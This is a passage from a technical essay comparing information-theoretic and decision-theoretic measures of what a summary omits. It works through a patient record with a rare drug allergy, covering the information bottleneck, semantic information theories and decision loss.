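If the summary has room for one fact, plain mutual information selects a routine fact, because a routine fact carries 1 bit and the allergy carries only 0.141. The bottleneck selects the allergy because it has the lowest value in the last column. This is the first measure so far to select the allergy without anyone assigning it a weight, but it does so only because someone named the allergy as Y.

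Tishby and colleagues show that this choice of Y also determines a distortion measure. In the best rule, the penalty for representing source *x* by summary *z* is

D(*x*, *z*) = Σ p(*y*|*x*) × log [p(*y*|*x*) / p(*y*|*z*)]

where the sum is over the possible values *y* of the relevance variable. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra surprise on average for someone who predicts Y from the summary instead of the source. If a summary leaves out the allergy, the penalty is the surprise of the missing entry, which averages 0.141 bits. Leaving out a routine fact has no penalty at all, since routine facts don't help to predict the allergy.

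For small problems, a computer can find the best rule with a version of the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. This version uses D as the distortion and adds a step to each round that recalculates the probabilities p(*y*|*z*) from the current rule. Because of the added step, the algorithm may settle on a rule that is only locally the best, as Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020) explain in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*. They add that for complicated distributions an exact solution seems impossible, even numerically. The distribution of real documents is complicated, so anyone who applies the bottleneck to text has to approximate.

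### Sufficient summaries and hidden targets

The bottleneck relaxes an older idea from statistics, the sufficient statistic, which is a function of the data that keeps all the information they contain about some target. For example, the number of heads in 100 tosses is sufficient for estimating a coin's bias, because the order of the tosses adds nothing. A summary Z is sufficient for a target Y if it predicts Y as well as the full source X does, so that I(Z; Y) = I(X; Y). The full source is trivially sufficient, so statisticians look for a minimal sufficient statistic, one that can be computed from any other sufficient statistic. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy describe the bottleneck as an approximate version of this. It lets a summary lose a little information about Y in return for being shorter.

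At first, only intuition supported the choice of mutual information as the measure of relevance, according to *On the Information Bottleneck Problems* (2020), a survey. A firmer justification came later from the remote source coding problem, in which an encoder observes X but the receiver has to estimate Y, which the encoder can't observe directly. For instance, a doctor's notes contain symptoms and test results, while the reader wants to know the disease. The receiver assigns a probability to each possible value of Y and is scored by the logarithmic loss, log(1/q), where q is the probability it assigned to the true value.

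The receiver's best answer is the true probability of each value given the summary, p(*y*|*z*). The average loss is then H(Y|Z), which equals H(Y) − I(Z; Y). H(Y) does not depend on the summary, so keeping the loss below a limit is the same as keeping I(Z; Y) above H(Y) minus that limit. The lowest rate that achieves this is the solution to the bottleneck problem. *Exponential Error Bounds for Information Bottleneck Source Coding Problems* (2025) traces the connection to Gilad-Bachrach and colleagues and credits Courtade and Weissman with making it precise.

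Logarithmic loss, unlike mutual information, can also measure the error a doctor makes by reading too much into an omission. Suppose a program never mentions allergies, but the doctor gives an unmentioned allergy a probability of only 0.1%. The doctor's average logarithmic loss is 0.201 bits, compared with 0.141 bits for a doctor who knows that the program never mentions allergies. A doctor who treats the omission as proof that there is no allergy has an infinite average loss.

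### What researchers have chosen as Y

Researchers applying the bottleneck to summaries have had to choose Y. In *BottleSum*, West, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) chose the next sentence of the document, reasoning that writers tend to carry important information forward and drop details. In their example, a sentence about Hong Kong mentions its population of over 7 million, and the next sentence reports the city's return to Chinese control in 1997. This makes the city's period under British rule relevant and its population a detail. A method that tries to reconstruct the original sentence would keep the population because it is hard to guess.

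Their program starts with the full sentence and repeatedly deletes up to three consecutive words. It considers only deletions that make the sentence more probable according to GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, because West and colleagues take higher probability as a sign that the sentence carries less information. Among the remaining candidates, it picks the one that makes the next sentence most probable. The procedure omits β because they had no way to choose its value without example summaries. On two standard collections of news sentences, the program's summaries matched human-written ones more closely than those of other methods that learn without examples.

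The next sentence is readily available for almost any text, but it reflects what the writer thought of next rather than what the reader needs. Suppose a record reads "The patient, who is allergic to penicillin, fell and broke a hip," and continues "Surgery is planned for tomorrow." The broken hip predicts the surgery and the allergy hardly does, so the program could well delete the allergy.

Ju, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Information Bottleneck for Scientific Document Summarization*, summarize whole papers, using "guiding signals" as Y. One signal is ten keyphrases that a program extracts from the paper, and the other is the paper's category, such as mathematics or computer science. Their method scores each sentence by how closely it relates to the signals, keeps the best fifty, and then looks for a sequence of ten that reads smoothly. Adding the category to the keyphrases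 slightly reduced the summaries' overlap with the papers' abstracts on all three datasets. The category does little to distinguish sentences within a paper, since most of them belong to the same field. Keyphrases are more specific, but they too come from the document and favor what it discusses at length, so they are unlikely to include a side effect that a drug trial reports in one sentence.

*VIBE* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead takes Y from the reader's task. It generates several text summaries of a video and selects the most useful one. The task is either to identify the field of a research paper from a recorded talk, given 12 options, or to answer questions about what happened in a traffic clip. A summary's utility score measures how much it helps a model predict the correct answer from a version of the video with key content hidden. Its grounding score measures how much the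 video helps a model fill in words missing from the summary.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on 243 people, who answered questions after watching a video or reading a summary. On a set of long videos, choosing summaries by utility raised accuracy by up to 40%, and choosing them by grounding raised it by up to 27.6%. Accuracy also had a strong positive correlation with the utility score. These results are better evidence than agreement with reference summaries, because they show what people could do with the text. But the utility score requires the correct answer for each video, so it can compare summaries only after someone has answered the question. A hospital needs the summary before anyone has checked the record. Without answers, Chen and colleagues use the grounding score, which again measures information about the source without regard to a task.

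### When a short version is enough

A program may summarize a record in two stages, first extracting the parts that matter for some purpose and then condensing the extract into a note. Armstrong (2026), in *Source-Side Sufficiency for the Information Bottleneck*, asks when this is no worse than condensing the full record directly, whatever the length of the note. The extract, V, must be sufficient for Y, meaning that once V is known, the rest of the record adds nothing to a prediction of Y. The whole trade-off curve between information about the source and information about Y is then the same for the extract as for the full record.

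The proof takes any note-writing rule that uses the full record and averages it over all records with the same extract. The new rule uses only the extract and reveals exactly as much about Y, but its rate is lower by I(Z; X | V), the number of bits the original rule used for irrelevant detail. If Y is the allergy, the allergy entry alone is a sufficient extract. A note with all four facts has a rate of 3.141 bits, and exactly 3 of those bits are irrelevant detail.

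For the four-fact note, the averaged rule reports the allergy correctly and fills in the routine facts at random. The bottleneck rates the resulting note above the truthful one because it contains just as much information about the allergy and less about everything else. The formula doesn't penalize false statements about facts outside Y, so the bottleneck can't replace a check for commission errors. The selection rule of Chen and colleagues avoids this problem by rewarding information about the source instead of penalizing it.

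Armstrong also proves that, under logarithmic loss, a sufficient extract allows the same best result as the full source for any number of possible messages. This holds even when each source is summarized separately, whereas many results in rate-distortion theory hold only when long blocks of sources are compressed together.

When the source fully determines the answer to a question, an extract is sufficient for that question only if all records with the same extract have the same answer. The three routine facts are sufficient for any question about those facts but useless for questions about the allergy. An extract that says only "probably not cancer" can be correct and still be insufficient for predicting cancer, because it treats a patient with a 1% risk like one with a 49% risk. Armstrong concludes that "sufficient summary" is incomplete without a named task, and that each task needs its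 own check. The theorem doesn't cover extracts that are only nearly sufficient, which probably includes most real ones.

### Bits and stakes

When Y is a fact stated in the source, as the allergy is, β can't express how serious an omission is, because it works only as a switch. Armstrong shows that the best summary is blank when β is below 1 and reports Y in full when β is above 1, so raising β from 2 to 2,000 doesn't change the summary. At exactly 1, both are equally good, as is every partial report on the curve between them. The bottleneck still doesn't distinguish the allergy from the equally rare bunion operation.

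The problem gets worse when the reader needs two facts. Suppose the hospital needs to know the patient's allergy status and one of the routine facts, whether the patient wants vegetarian meals, so Y is now the pair. If the summary has room for only one, the bottleneck selects the meal preference, because it provides 1 bit about Y and the allergy status provides 0.141. Specifying Y excludes facts the reader doesn't need, but the bottleneck still drops the rarer of the needed facts first.

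Ju and colleagues give each of their two signals its own coefficient, and the same method would work here. Keeping the allergy scores better than keeping the meals if a bit about the allergy has more than about 7 times the weight of a bit about meals. When the distortion was the share of wrong facts, the corresponding weight was 25. The harm from an allergic reaction is the same in both calculations, so the thresholds don't measure it. They show only how much weight is needed to offset each formula's bias toward common facts.

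*Bregman Divergence Bounds and Universality Properties of the Logarithmic Loss* (2018) argues that using logarithmic loss in remote source coding brings "universality guarantees", so a summary designed for logarithmic loss is also a reasonable choice under other measures of error. The guarantee is complete when a summary is sufficient for Y, because the summary is then as good as the source for every decision whose outcome depends on the source only through Y. But when a summary loses information about Y, the number of bits lost doesn't determine the harm. Losing 0.141 bits about a drug allergy could lead to a mild rash in one hospital and a death in another, and a signal that carries more bits can even be less useful to a reader. To tell these cases apart, a measure has to include what the reader might do and how much harm each mistake would cause.

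## Theories of semantic information

A measure of meaning might make it unnecessary to name a target. If a formula could measure the meaning in each statement, a summarizer could keep the most meaningful statements, whoever the reader was. Shannon's theory has no such formula, because he set meaning aside as "irrelevant to the engineering problem". Philosophers, physicists and engineers have since tried to supply one. They distinguish semantic information, which such a formula would measure, from syntactic information, the statistical correlation that mutual information measures.

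### Content as improbability

Carnap and Bar-Hillel (1952), in *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information*, measure the information in a statement by what it rules out. *Semantic Information* (1953) is their shorter account of the theory. They start with a simple language that has fixed lists of individuals and yes/no properties. A state-description specifies which properties each individual has, so it describes one complete way the world could be. Their example is a census of three people, each male or female and young or old, which has 64 state-descriptions. The statement "*a* is male and young, and *b* is female and young" holds in 4 of them, and its content is the set of 60 that it excludes.

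They give two measures of the amount of content, where p is the probability of the statement:

cont = 1 − p

inf = log₂(1/p)

If all 64 state-descriptions are equally likely, the census statement has a probability of 1/16, a cont of 15/16 and an inf of 4 bits. Carnap and Bar-Hillel kept both measures because neither satisfied all their intuitions. In a series of independent statements, each with a probability of 1/2, the first adds 1/2 to cont, the second 1/4 and the third 1/8, although the third seems as informative as the first. Each adds 1 bit to inf. But if two statements each leave 32 of the 64 state-descriptions open and have only one in common, each has an inf of 1 bit and their joint inf is 6 bits.

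Inf has the same formula as surprise, but Carnap and Bar-Hillel derive the probability from the language itself, before any evidence. A property and its negation then start out equally likely, so "allergic" and "not allergic" each carry 1 bit. The theory also defines inf relative to evidence. That version is the right one for the patient record, because the 2% rate of allergies is evidence. The table uses such known rates as the probabilities.

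| Statement | Probability | cont | inf, bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allergic | 0.02 | 0.98 | 5.64 |
| Not allergic | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| One routine fact | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Plays the zither | 0.02 | 0.98 | 5.64 |
| Allergic or not allergic | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Allergic and not allergic | 0 | 1 | infinite |

One advantage of scoring single statements, rather than averaging as entropy does, is that a summarizer can use the scores to choose facts separately for each patient. The earlier examples fixed which facts every summary would contain. Suppose instead that the summarizer has room for three of the four facts and drops the least surprising one for each patient. An allergic patient's summary then states the allergy and omits a routine fact, while everyone else's omits "not allergic". A reader who knows this rule still learns every patient's allergy status.

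The rule keeps the allergy in the summary only because allergies are rare. An equally rare hobby, such as playing the zither, scores just as high, and a hobby shared by 1% of patients would carry 6.64 bits and displace the allergy from a summary with room for one fact. If half the patients on a ward took a blood thinner, the fact that a patient takes one would carry only 1 bit, however dangerous it would be for a surgeon not to know it.

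Carnap and Bar-Hillel measure what an ideal receiver would learn from a statement. This receiver has a perfect memory and knows all of logic and mathematics, so "17 × 19 = 323" carries no information. They did not intend to measure importance, and they say it does not concern them whether information is "scientifically valuable or not". They leave real senders and receivers to a separate field, pragmatics. People's interests do affect the choice of vocabulary, however. If a census has no question about allergies, none of its state-descriptions will mention them.

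### Requiring information to be true

The last row of the table shows that a contradiction has the highest possible content, because it excludes every state-description. Carnap and Bar-Hillel accept this odd but well-known result and remark that such a sentence "is too informative to be true". Few summaries contain outright contradictions, but the measures also count ordinary falsehoods as information. For example, a program that invents an allergy for a healthy patient adds 5.64 bits to the summary.

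In *Outline of a Theory of Strongly Semantic Information*, Floridi (2004) calls the result that contradictions carry the most information the Bar-Hillel–Carnap paradox, and answers it by requiring information to be true. He scores a statement by its discrepancy ϑ from the actual situation, on a scale from −1 to 1. A complete and accurate description has a discrepancy of 0. For a true but incomplete statement, ϑ is the share of all possible situations that are consistent with it. For a false statement, ϑ is minus the share of its component claims that are wrong. Informativeness is 1 − ϑ².

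The patient record has sixteen possible states, so the formulas give these scores:

| Summary | ϑ | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|
| Four facts, all correct | 0 | 1 |
| Three facts, all correct | 2/16 | 0.984 |
| Two facts, both correct | 4/16 | 0.938 |
| Four facts, one of them wrong | −1/4 | 0.938 |
| Blank page | 1 | 0 |

One wrong entry lowers the score as much as two missing ones, which is a defensible way to weigh commission errors against omissions. But the score doesn't depend on which fact is missing or wrong. A summary that says an allergic patient has no allergies scores 0.938, the same as one that gets a meal preference wrong. Floridi also removed probability from the measure, so the allergy gets no extra weight for being rare.

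Coghill (2025), in *Towards a Measure Theory of Semantic Information*, argues that Floridi's theory does not solve the paradox either. Floridi requires contradictions to have a discrepancy (ϑ) of −1 and hence no informativeness, but his formula for false statements doesn't produce that value. In "allergic and not allergic", one of the two claims must be true, so ϑ is −1/2 and the informativeness is 0.75. A summary with all four facts wrong has a discrepancy of −1, although it could correctly describe another patient. Coghill proposes a different measure, which gives contradictions a score of zero. It also makes any two messages that contradict each other equally informative, so "allergic" and "not allergic" would score the same.

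Other philosophers reject the truth requirement. Fresco and Michael, in *Information and veridicality*, argue that this requirement fails if information is to help explain human cognition, and that the paradox depends partly on treating "information" and "informativeness" as synonyms. The dispute matters little for summaries, because a separate check can remove false statements before anyone measures content. The remaining problem is to rank the true ones.

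### Information that a system needs to survive

Physics offers a way to rank them that takes account of consequences. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, count information as semantic if a system needs it to go on existing. They identify it by scrambling information and checking whether the system still persists:

1. Divide the world into a system and its environment, and choose a time span. Choose a viability function, which scores how well the system persists. Kolchinsky and Wolpert use the negative of the entropy of the system's states, because only a tiny share of the possible arrangements of an organism's atoms are alive.
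2. Run the system from its real starting conditions and record its viability at the end.
3. Pair the system's starting states with environments at random, which destroys all mutual information between them. Leave the laws of the system's behavior unchanged and run it again. The fall in viability is the value of the information.
4. Repeat the run with partial scrambling. Sort the states of the environment into groups, so that the system can tell the groups apart but not the states within a group. Try every possible grouping.
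5. Among the groupings that leave viability unchanged, find the one that preserves the least mutual information. That amount is the semantic information.

A bird that remembers where it hid its food is more likely to die if it is moved to a random forest, so its memory has a high value. Moving a rock to another field doesn't change how long it lasts, so any correlations it has with its surroundings have almost no value. The value can also be negative, as it is for a mutant bacterium that detects food and swims away from it.

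Kolchinsky and Wolpert test the method on a simulated agent that stands in the middle of a row of five locations and knows which one contains food, which is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, of information. The agent can eat any food within one step, so scrambling the differences between the second, third and fourth locations doesn't affect its survival. The food is in this middle group with probability 3/5 and at each end with probability 1/5, which leaves 1.37 bits of semantic information. The value of the information is measured separately, as the fall in viability under full scrambling, and is 22.1 bits. This distinction is useful for judging summaries because a fact can have few bits and a high value.

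Later work has extended the framework to other simulated organisms. *Semantic Information in a model of Resource Gathering Agents* (2023) applies it to foraging agents. *The Physics of Life* (2025), a review, describes a foraging model in which viability is the forager's expected lifetime. In this model too, scrambling some correlations with the environment did not shorten the forager's life, but beyond a threshold, further noise steadily reduced survival.

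Whether a detail in a medical summary contains semantic information depends on what counts as the system. If the system is the doctor alone, the allergy entry contains none, because the patient's allergy doesn't affect the doctor's survival. If the system includes the patient, the allergy entry contains semantic information, but the mention of the zither still doesn't. Most summaries, such as those of contracts or meetings, have no bearing on anyone's survival.

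In such cases, a reader's success at some goal can replace viability, and the rest of the procedure stays the same. Kolchinsky and Wolpert object to goal-based definitions because a scientist who assigns a goal to a bacterium measures what matters to the scientist. They admit that the scientist also chooses the viability function, but reply that this function applies to any physical system and that almost every goal requires survival. Their objection is weaker for human readers, who have their own goals and can often state them.

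Suppose a doctor aims to give every patient a suitable antibiotic and prescribes penicillin unless the record lists an allergy. Shuffling the allergy entries among patients leaves 98% of allergic patients with a record that lists no allergy. Then 1.96% of all patients get a drug that could kill them, and another 1.96% go without it needlessly. Shuffling the routine facts or the zither entries doesn't affect who gets a suitable antibiotic. The semantic information is therefore 0.141 of the record's 3.141 bits, all of it about the allergy. This measure distinguishes the allergy from an equally rare hobby without weighting the facts, but somebody had to specify the doctor's goal.

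Shuffling an entry also differs from omitting it, because the doctor in this test still trusts the record. The test therefore measures the damage from errors of commission. A doctor who finds no allergy entry might ask the patient and harm nobody, or might assume there is no allergy and endanger the full 2%. Measuring an omission requires a further assumption about how the reader reacts to a gap.

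### Influence without survival

Bartlett (2024), in *Causal Leverage Density*, keeps the scrambling and drops the survival criterion. One reason is that some meaningful information has little to do with the survival of whoever holds it. Bartlett's example is the Buddha, whose teachings changed the world over 2,500 years but might have made no difference to the length of his own life. The new measure compares the probabilities of the system's possible final states with scrambling (p̂) and without it (p):

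causal leverage density = D_JS(p, p̂) / number of bits scrambled

D_JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. It is zero if they are identical and 1 bit if they have no outcome in common. The density is therefore high when scrambling a small amount of information greatly changes the future.

Without survival, the measure can rank a routine fact above a life-threatening one, as the patient record shows. Suppose the only outcomes of interest for the allergy entry are a reaction or no reaction. Shuffling the entries raises the chance of a reaction from 0 to 1.96%, a divergence of 0.0099 bits. Dividing by the 0.141 bits scrambled gives a density of 0.07. Now suppose the record also states whether the patient wants vegetarian meals, and the kitchen follows it. Shuffling those entries raises the chance of a wrong meal from 0 to 50%, a divergence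 of 0.31 bits for 1 bit scrambled. The density for meals is therefore 0.31, more than four times the density for a lethal allergy.

The divergence depends only on the probabilities of the outcomes, so a death counts the same as an equally likely rash. It also doesn't depend on whether a change is for the better. The measure is useful for finding out whether a piece of information has any effect, but assessing its importance requires judging how much the outcomes matter. Bartlett's version also requires the investigator to choose the time span and the information to scramble.

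### A hidden state behind the text

Engineers who design communication systems take a more modest approach. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Characterizing Semantic Information* (Liu, Zhang and Poor, 2021) uses the same set-up as the remote source coding problem that justifies the information bottleneck. The compressor observes a text, image or signal X and can only infer the hidden state S, which stands for the meaning. *An Indirect Rate-Distortion Characterization for Semantic Sources* (Liu, Shao and colleagues, 2022) includes the example of speech, where the hidden state is the sequence of words and the observation is the sound. A listener may want both, because the sound also conveys emotion and helps to identify the speaker.

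In a hospital, S could be whether the patient has an allergy, and X the record. A record can list an allergy the patient doesn't have or miss one they do. A is what the reader concludes or does after reading the summary, and d(*s*, *a*) is the loss when the true state is *s* and the reader concludes or does *a*. The summarizer can't calculate this loss because it never observes *s*, but the average loss can be rewritten without the hidden state.

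The summary comes from the text alone and the reader has no other source, so S → X → A is a Markov chain. Once the text is known, A gives no further information about S, and the joint probability p(*s*, *x*, *a*) equals p(*x*, *a*) × p(*s*|*x*). The average loss is therefore

E[d(S, A)] = Σ p(*x*, *a*) × Σ p(*s*|*x*) × d(*s*, *a*)

where the first sum is over texts and actions and the second is over hidden states. The second sum depends only on *x* and *a*, so it is an ordinary distortion measure on the text:

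d′(*x*, *a*) = E[d(S, *a*) | X = *x*]

Substituting it gives E[d(S, A)] = E[d′(X, A)]. Any loss on the hidden state becomes a loss on the text, so the usual rate-distortion theory applies. Dobrushin and Tsybakov studied this indirect problem in 1962, and Witsenhausen gave the reduction a general form in 1980, before engineers became interested in meaning.

For example, suppose a record mentions a childhood rash after penicillin, and 10% of patients with such records are allergic. Suppose also that giving penicillin to an allergic patient carries a loss of 100, and withholding it from a patient who is not allergic carries a loss of 1. Giving the drug then has a distortion of 0.1 × 100 = 10, and withholding it has a distortion of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. A summary that omits the rash and leads the doctor to prescribe penicillin therefore incurs a penalty of 10, even though nobody has observed whether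 this patient is allergic. Omitting the zither adds no penalty because it doesn't change what the doctor does.

Even a doctor with the full record faces an average loss of 0.9 here, because the record leaves the allergy uncertain. No summary can remove that part of the loss, so it should not count against any summary. When the text gives the hidden state explicitly, as the four-fact record does, this unavoidable loss disappears and d′ is the loss for that state.

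Liu and colleagues also limit a second distortion, between the text and its reproduction, and find the lowest rate that meets both limits. At a fixed rate, the two limits can conflict. Suppose a summary of the patient record has room for one fact, and each distortion is a simple error rate.

| Fact kept | Errors about the allergy | Average error over four facts |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 0 | 0.375 |
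| One routine fact | 0.02 | 0.255 |

Liu and colleagues also allow a weighted sum of the two distortions. In this example, keeping the allergy gives the lower sum only if allergy errors have more than six times the weight of text errors. Their theorem assumes that a coder compresses independent sources in long blocks. Real documents do not meet this assumption, but the reduction to d′ holds even for a single summary.

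In this model, the purpose determines the choice of both the hidden state and the loss. The information bottleneck corresponds to fixing the loss as logarithmic loss, which leaves only the hidden state to choose. Here any loss can be used, so a missed allergy can count as a hundred times as bad as a needless precaution, and a hobby can be given no weight. The mathematics does not determine these weights. Liu and colleagues write that a universal definition of semantic information, independent of any task, "still appears elusive". Charalambous, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Goal-Oriented Communication in Multi-Agent Systems*, likewise hold that the goal of a communication provides the context for defining its semantics.

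None of these theories removes the need to name a task. Carnap and Bar-Hillel's measures come closest to doing without a purpose, but they can't distinguish the importance of an allergy from that of a hobby. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's theory can, because its viability function makes survival the purpose. Bartlett removes the viability function and so loses this distinction. The hidden-state model takes the purpose as an explicit input, and its loss d can be interpreted directly as the harm that follows from a reader's action.

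## Measuring loss by its effect on a decision

Decision loss is the extra expected cost to a reader who acts on the summary instead of the source. To calculate it, someone must specify the actions open to the reader, the cost of each action for each possible source, and the probability of each source. If c(*a*, *x*) is the cost of action *a* when the source is *x*, then

decision loss = E[min E[c(*a*, X) | Z]] − E[min c(*a*, X)]

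where both minima are over the actions. In the first term, the reader sees the summary Z, averages the cost of each action over the sources that could have produced it, and takes the cheapest action. In the second term, the reader sees the source itself. The difference can't be negative, because a reader with the source could always take the action that the summary would have led to. If the source leaves the relevant facts uncertain, c(*a*, *x*) is the expected cost given that source.

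In the patient record example, suppose the doctor is deciding whether to give penicillin. Giving it to an allergic patient causes 100 units of harm, withholding it from anyone else causes 5, and correct choices cause none. The expected harm is therefore zero if the doctor knows the allergy status, but a doctor whose summary omits it must treat all patients alike. The last column repeats the calculation with the harm from withholding reduced to 1.

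| Policy without the allergy fact | Withholding costs 5 | Withholding costs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Give penicillin to everyone | 0.02 × 100 = 2 | 0.02 × 100 = 2 |
| Give it to nobody | 0.98 × 5 = 4.9 | 0.98 × 1 = 0.98 |
| Decision loss | 2 | 0.98 |

The penalty for omitting a routine fact or the old bunion operation is zero in both columns. We didn't have to weight the facts to get this result, because the penalties are assigned to outcomes.

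With two actions, the loss is the smaller of the two expected regrets, a result that *Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability* (2026) derives in general form. If the harm from an allergic reaction were 1,000 instead of 100, giving everyone penicillin would have an expected harm of 20, so the doctor would withhold it and the loss would be 4.9. If the harm were a million, the loss would still be 4.9. Decision loss, like mutual information, is calculated for a reader who knows which facts the summary never mentions, and such a reader would withhold penicillin. A doctor who takes the omission to mean "no allergy" would go on prescribing it, with an expected harm of 20,000. Decision loss is therefore the least that any reader of the summary can lose, and real readers may lose more. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) notes the same limitation in its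 own measure, since people may misinterpret a signal or give it the wrong weight.

### The value of information

Decision loss is the value of the information in the original minus the value of the information in the summary. *One if by Land, Two if by Sea* (2026) traces the concept of value of information to David Blackwell's work on comparing experiments. Information's value is how much it reduces the lowest expected cost a decision-maker can achieve. The doctor's lowest expected cost is 2 without any information about the patient and 0 with the full record, so the record is worth 2. A summary of the three routine facts is worth 0, so its decision loss is again 2.

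Decision loss can also serve as the distortion in Shannon's rate-distortion function. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning* (Min and Russo, 2023) studies a decision-maker who receives messages about a changing environment. To choose the best action every time, the decision-maker needs only enough bits to describe that action. In one of the paper's simulations, the rewards of two options fluctuated constantly, but the better option changed only five times in 1,000 periods. For the patient record, the 0.141 bits about the allergy are enough for zero loss, and a hospital that tolerates an average loss of 2 needs no bits.

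The number of bits lost also limits the decision loss. Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026), in *MaxIM*, prove such a bound for summaries that an AI system updates as it works. For a single decision, it reduces to

decision loss ≤ √2 × R × √I

where R is the largest possible cost and I is the information lost about the task-relevant target, in units of 1.44 bits. If nothing about the target is lost, the decision loss is zero. For the missing allergy, the bound is about 44 and the actual loss is 2, so it is a poor guide to how serious a partial loss is.

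### The average and the patient at hand

The average loss of 2 combines very different cases. If the doctor gives everyone penicillin, 49 patients in 50 lose nothing from the omission and one loses 100. Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, define the value of a single piece of news the same way. They use the updated beliefs to compare the action that was best before the news with the one that is best after it. The average of this value over all the news that might arrive is the value of the source, here 0.02 × 100 + 0.98 × 0 = 2.

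"Decision-critical" could refer to either number, which gives two possible criteria:

- **Average:** a fact is decision-critical if leaving it out of every summary raises the expected cost by more than a set tolerance.
- **Single case:** an omission is decision-critical if, for this source, the action chosen from the summary costs more than the best action by more than a set tolerance.

With a tolerance of 5, the allergy is critical by the single-case criterion for every patient who has it, but not by the average criterion. A hospital choosing between two programs needs the average criterion because it is buying summaries for patients it has not yet seen. A doctor checking whether one patient's summary has left out something critical needs the single-case criterion. Researchers can test the single-case criterion by having people decide from both versions, but a program that never mentions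 allergies passes for 49 patients in 50, so a small sample of records may not reveal the fault.

The loss in a single case should depend on what the source supports, not on what happens later. In the earlier example, the record of a childhood rash after penicillin implies a 10% chance of an allergy. Giving the drug has an expected harm of 10, and withholding it now has an expected harm of 4.5. If the summary omits the rash and the doctor prescribes the drug, the loss is the difference, 5.5, even if the patient has no reaction.

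When the loss from withholding penicillin is only 1, the doctor's best policy without the allergy information is to give it to nobody. The omission then doesn't harm allergic patients, but each of the others incurs a loss of 1. So whether an omission is critical for a given patient depends partly on what the doctor does by default.

Probabilities are sometimes unavailable. In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) instead score each unknown fact by its worst-case loss. They find the largest loss each plan could cause, whether or not the fact holds, and choose the plan for which that loss is smallest. That loss is the fact's score. In the patient record, prescribing risks a loss of 100 and withholding risks a loss of 5, so the safest plan is to withhold and the allergy fact scores 5.

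### Important facts that change nothing

Suppose the record also states that the patient's infection is fatal in 30% of cases, whichever drug the doctor chooses. This adds the same expected harm to both choices, so omitting it has zero loss by either criterion. Tang and colleagues give a similar example, a task about blending ingredients for candy. Today's price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but leaves the best blend unchanged, so a producer who doesn't know the price loses no profit by it. The price of maltose changes the best blend, so not knowing it lowers the producer's profit. The loss from omitting the prognosis would be different for a patient deciding whether to call the family, because the prognosis could change that decision.

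Evidence can also be too weak to change an action. Suppose giving penicillin to an allergic patient does 100 units of harm, and withholding it from a patient without the allergy does 5. The doctor should then withhold it once the chance of an allergy exceeds 5/105, or 4.8%. An entry that raises the chance from 2% to 4% is worth nothing because it doesn't change the decision, while one that raises it to 10% prevents 5.5 units of expected harm. Two entries that are each too weak to change the decision might together cross the threshold, so omitting both would do harm even though neither would matter on its own.

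The loss from an omission depends on what else the reader knows. In a scheduling task from Tang and colleagues, the fact that one vehicle had to return early scored 0.353 for a planner who knew only the official records and 0.007 for one who knew every other hidden fact. A limit on passengers' travel time scored 0 on its own and 0.141 once the planner knew the other facts. *Informational Substitutes* accounts for this by defining the value of a further signal as the value of both signals together minus the value of the one already known. A checker therefore can't find the total loss by scoring each omission separately and adding the scores.

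Language models are not yet good at this kind of judgment. Tang and colleagues paired facts that change the best plan with similar-sounding facts that don't, and let four frontier models question a simulated operator who knew both kinds. The models uncovered 39–52% of the facts that mattered and 32–41% of those that didn't. The models were planning rather than summarizing, but a summarizer also has to tell such facts apart.

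### Decision-Focused Summarization

An early program built on this idea replaced the reader with a predictive model. Hsu and Tan (2021), in *Decision-Focused Summarization*, first trained a model to make a prediction from full texts. Their program, DecSum, then built a summary from the source's own sentences, choosing them with three aims:

1. The model's prediction from the summary should be close to its prediction from the full text.
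2. The predictions the model makes from single sentences should be spread out in the summary much as they are in the full text.
3. The sentences should not repeat each other.

The second aim keeps a misleading summary from counting as a success just because it leads to the right prediction. If half of a restaurant's reviewers loved it and half hated it, the summary "It was fine" might produce the right predicted rating while hiding the disagreement.

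Hsu and Tan used Yelp reviews of 18,112 restaurants, holding out 3,623 restaurants to test DecSum. The model used a restaurant's first ten reviews to predict its average rating after fifty. DecSum condensed the ten reviews from about 1,600 tokens on average to roughly 50. The mean squared difference between the model's predictions from the summary and from the full text was 0.0005, compared with at least 0.34 for summarizers that used only the text. Much of this advantage came from using the same model to produce DecSum's summaries and to evaluate them. DecSum's summaries were also less grammatical and coherent than those of other methods.

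People then saw summaries of two restaurants in the same city with equal early ratings and guessed which would later be rated higher. They were right 54.7% of the time with DecSum, significantly better than chance, and between 48.8% and 50.7% of the time with three other methods. The model was right 85.5% of the time when given the DecSum summaries of the same pairs, so the summaries had kept the information it needed, but people could use little of it.

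DecSum does not use a cost function, so an error of a tenth of a star counts the same whether or not it would change anyone's choice of restaurant. A summary built this way also leaves out whatever the model ignores, which could include allergies.

### What a summary adds to what the reader knows

A doctor may already know some of what a summary contains. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, measure the value that a signal V adds to a person's existing decisions D:

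complementary value = R(D and V) − R(D)

R is the best expected payoff an ideal decision-maker could achieve from the information in parentheses. The formula does not require a list of what the person knows. Guo and colleagues reason that any information a person uses will show up as variation in their decisions.

For example, suppose the doctor asks patients about allergies and catches half of the allergic ones. The doctor's decisions then have an expected loss of 0.01 × 100 = 1, which the allergy entry lowers to 0. The entry has a complementary value of 1 to this doctor, compared with 2 to a doctor who never asks. Guo and colleagues also define a version for a single value of the signal. By that measure, the entry is worth 50 on average for allergic patients, because the doctor would have caught half of them anyway, and nothing for the rest.

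A high complementary value can mean that the person lacks the information or that the person has it and doesn't use it. The measure can't distinguish these cases, although the first calls for a fuller summary and the second for a clearer one.

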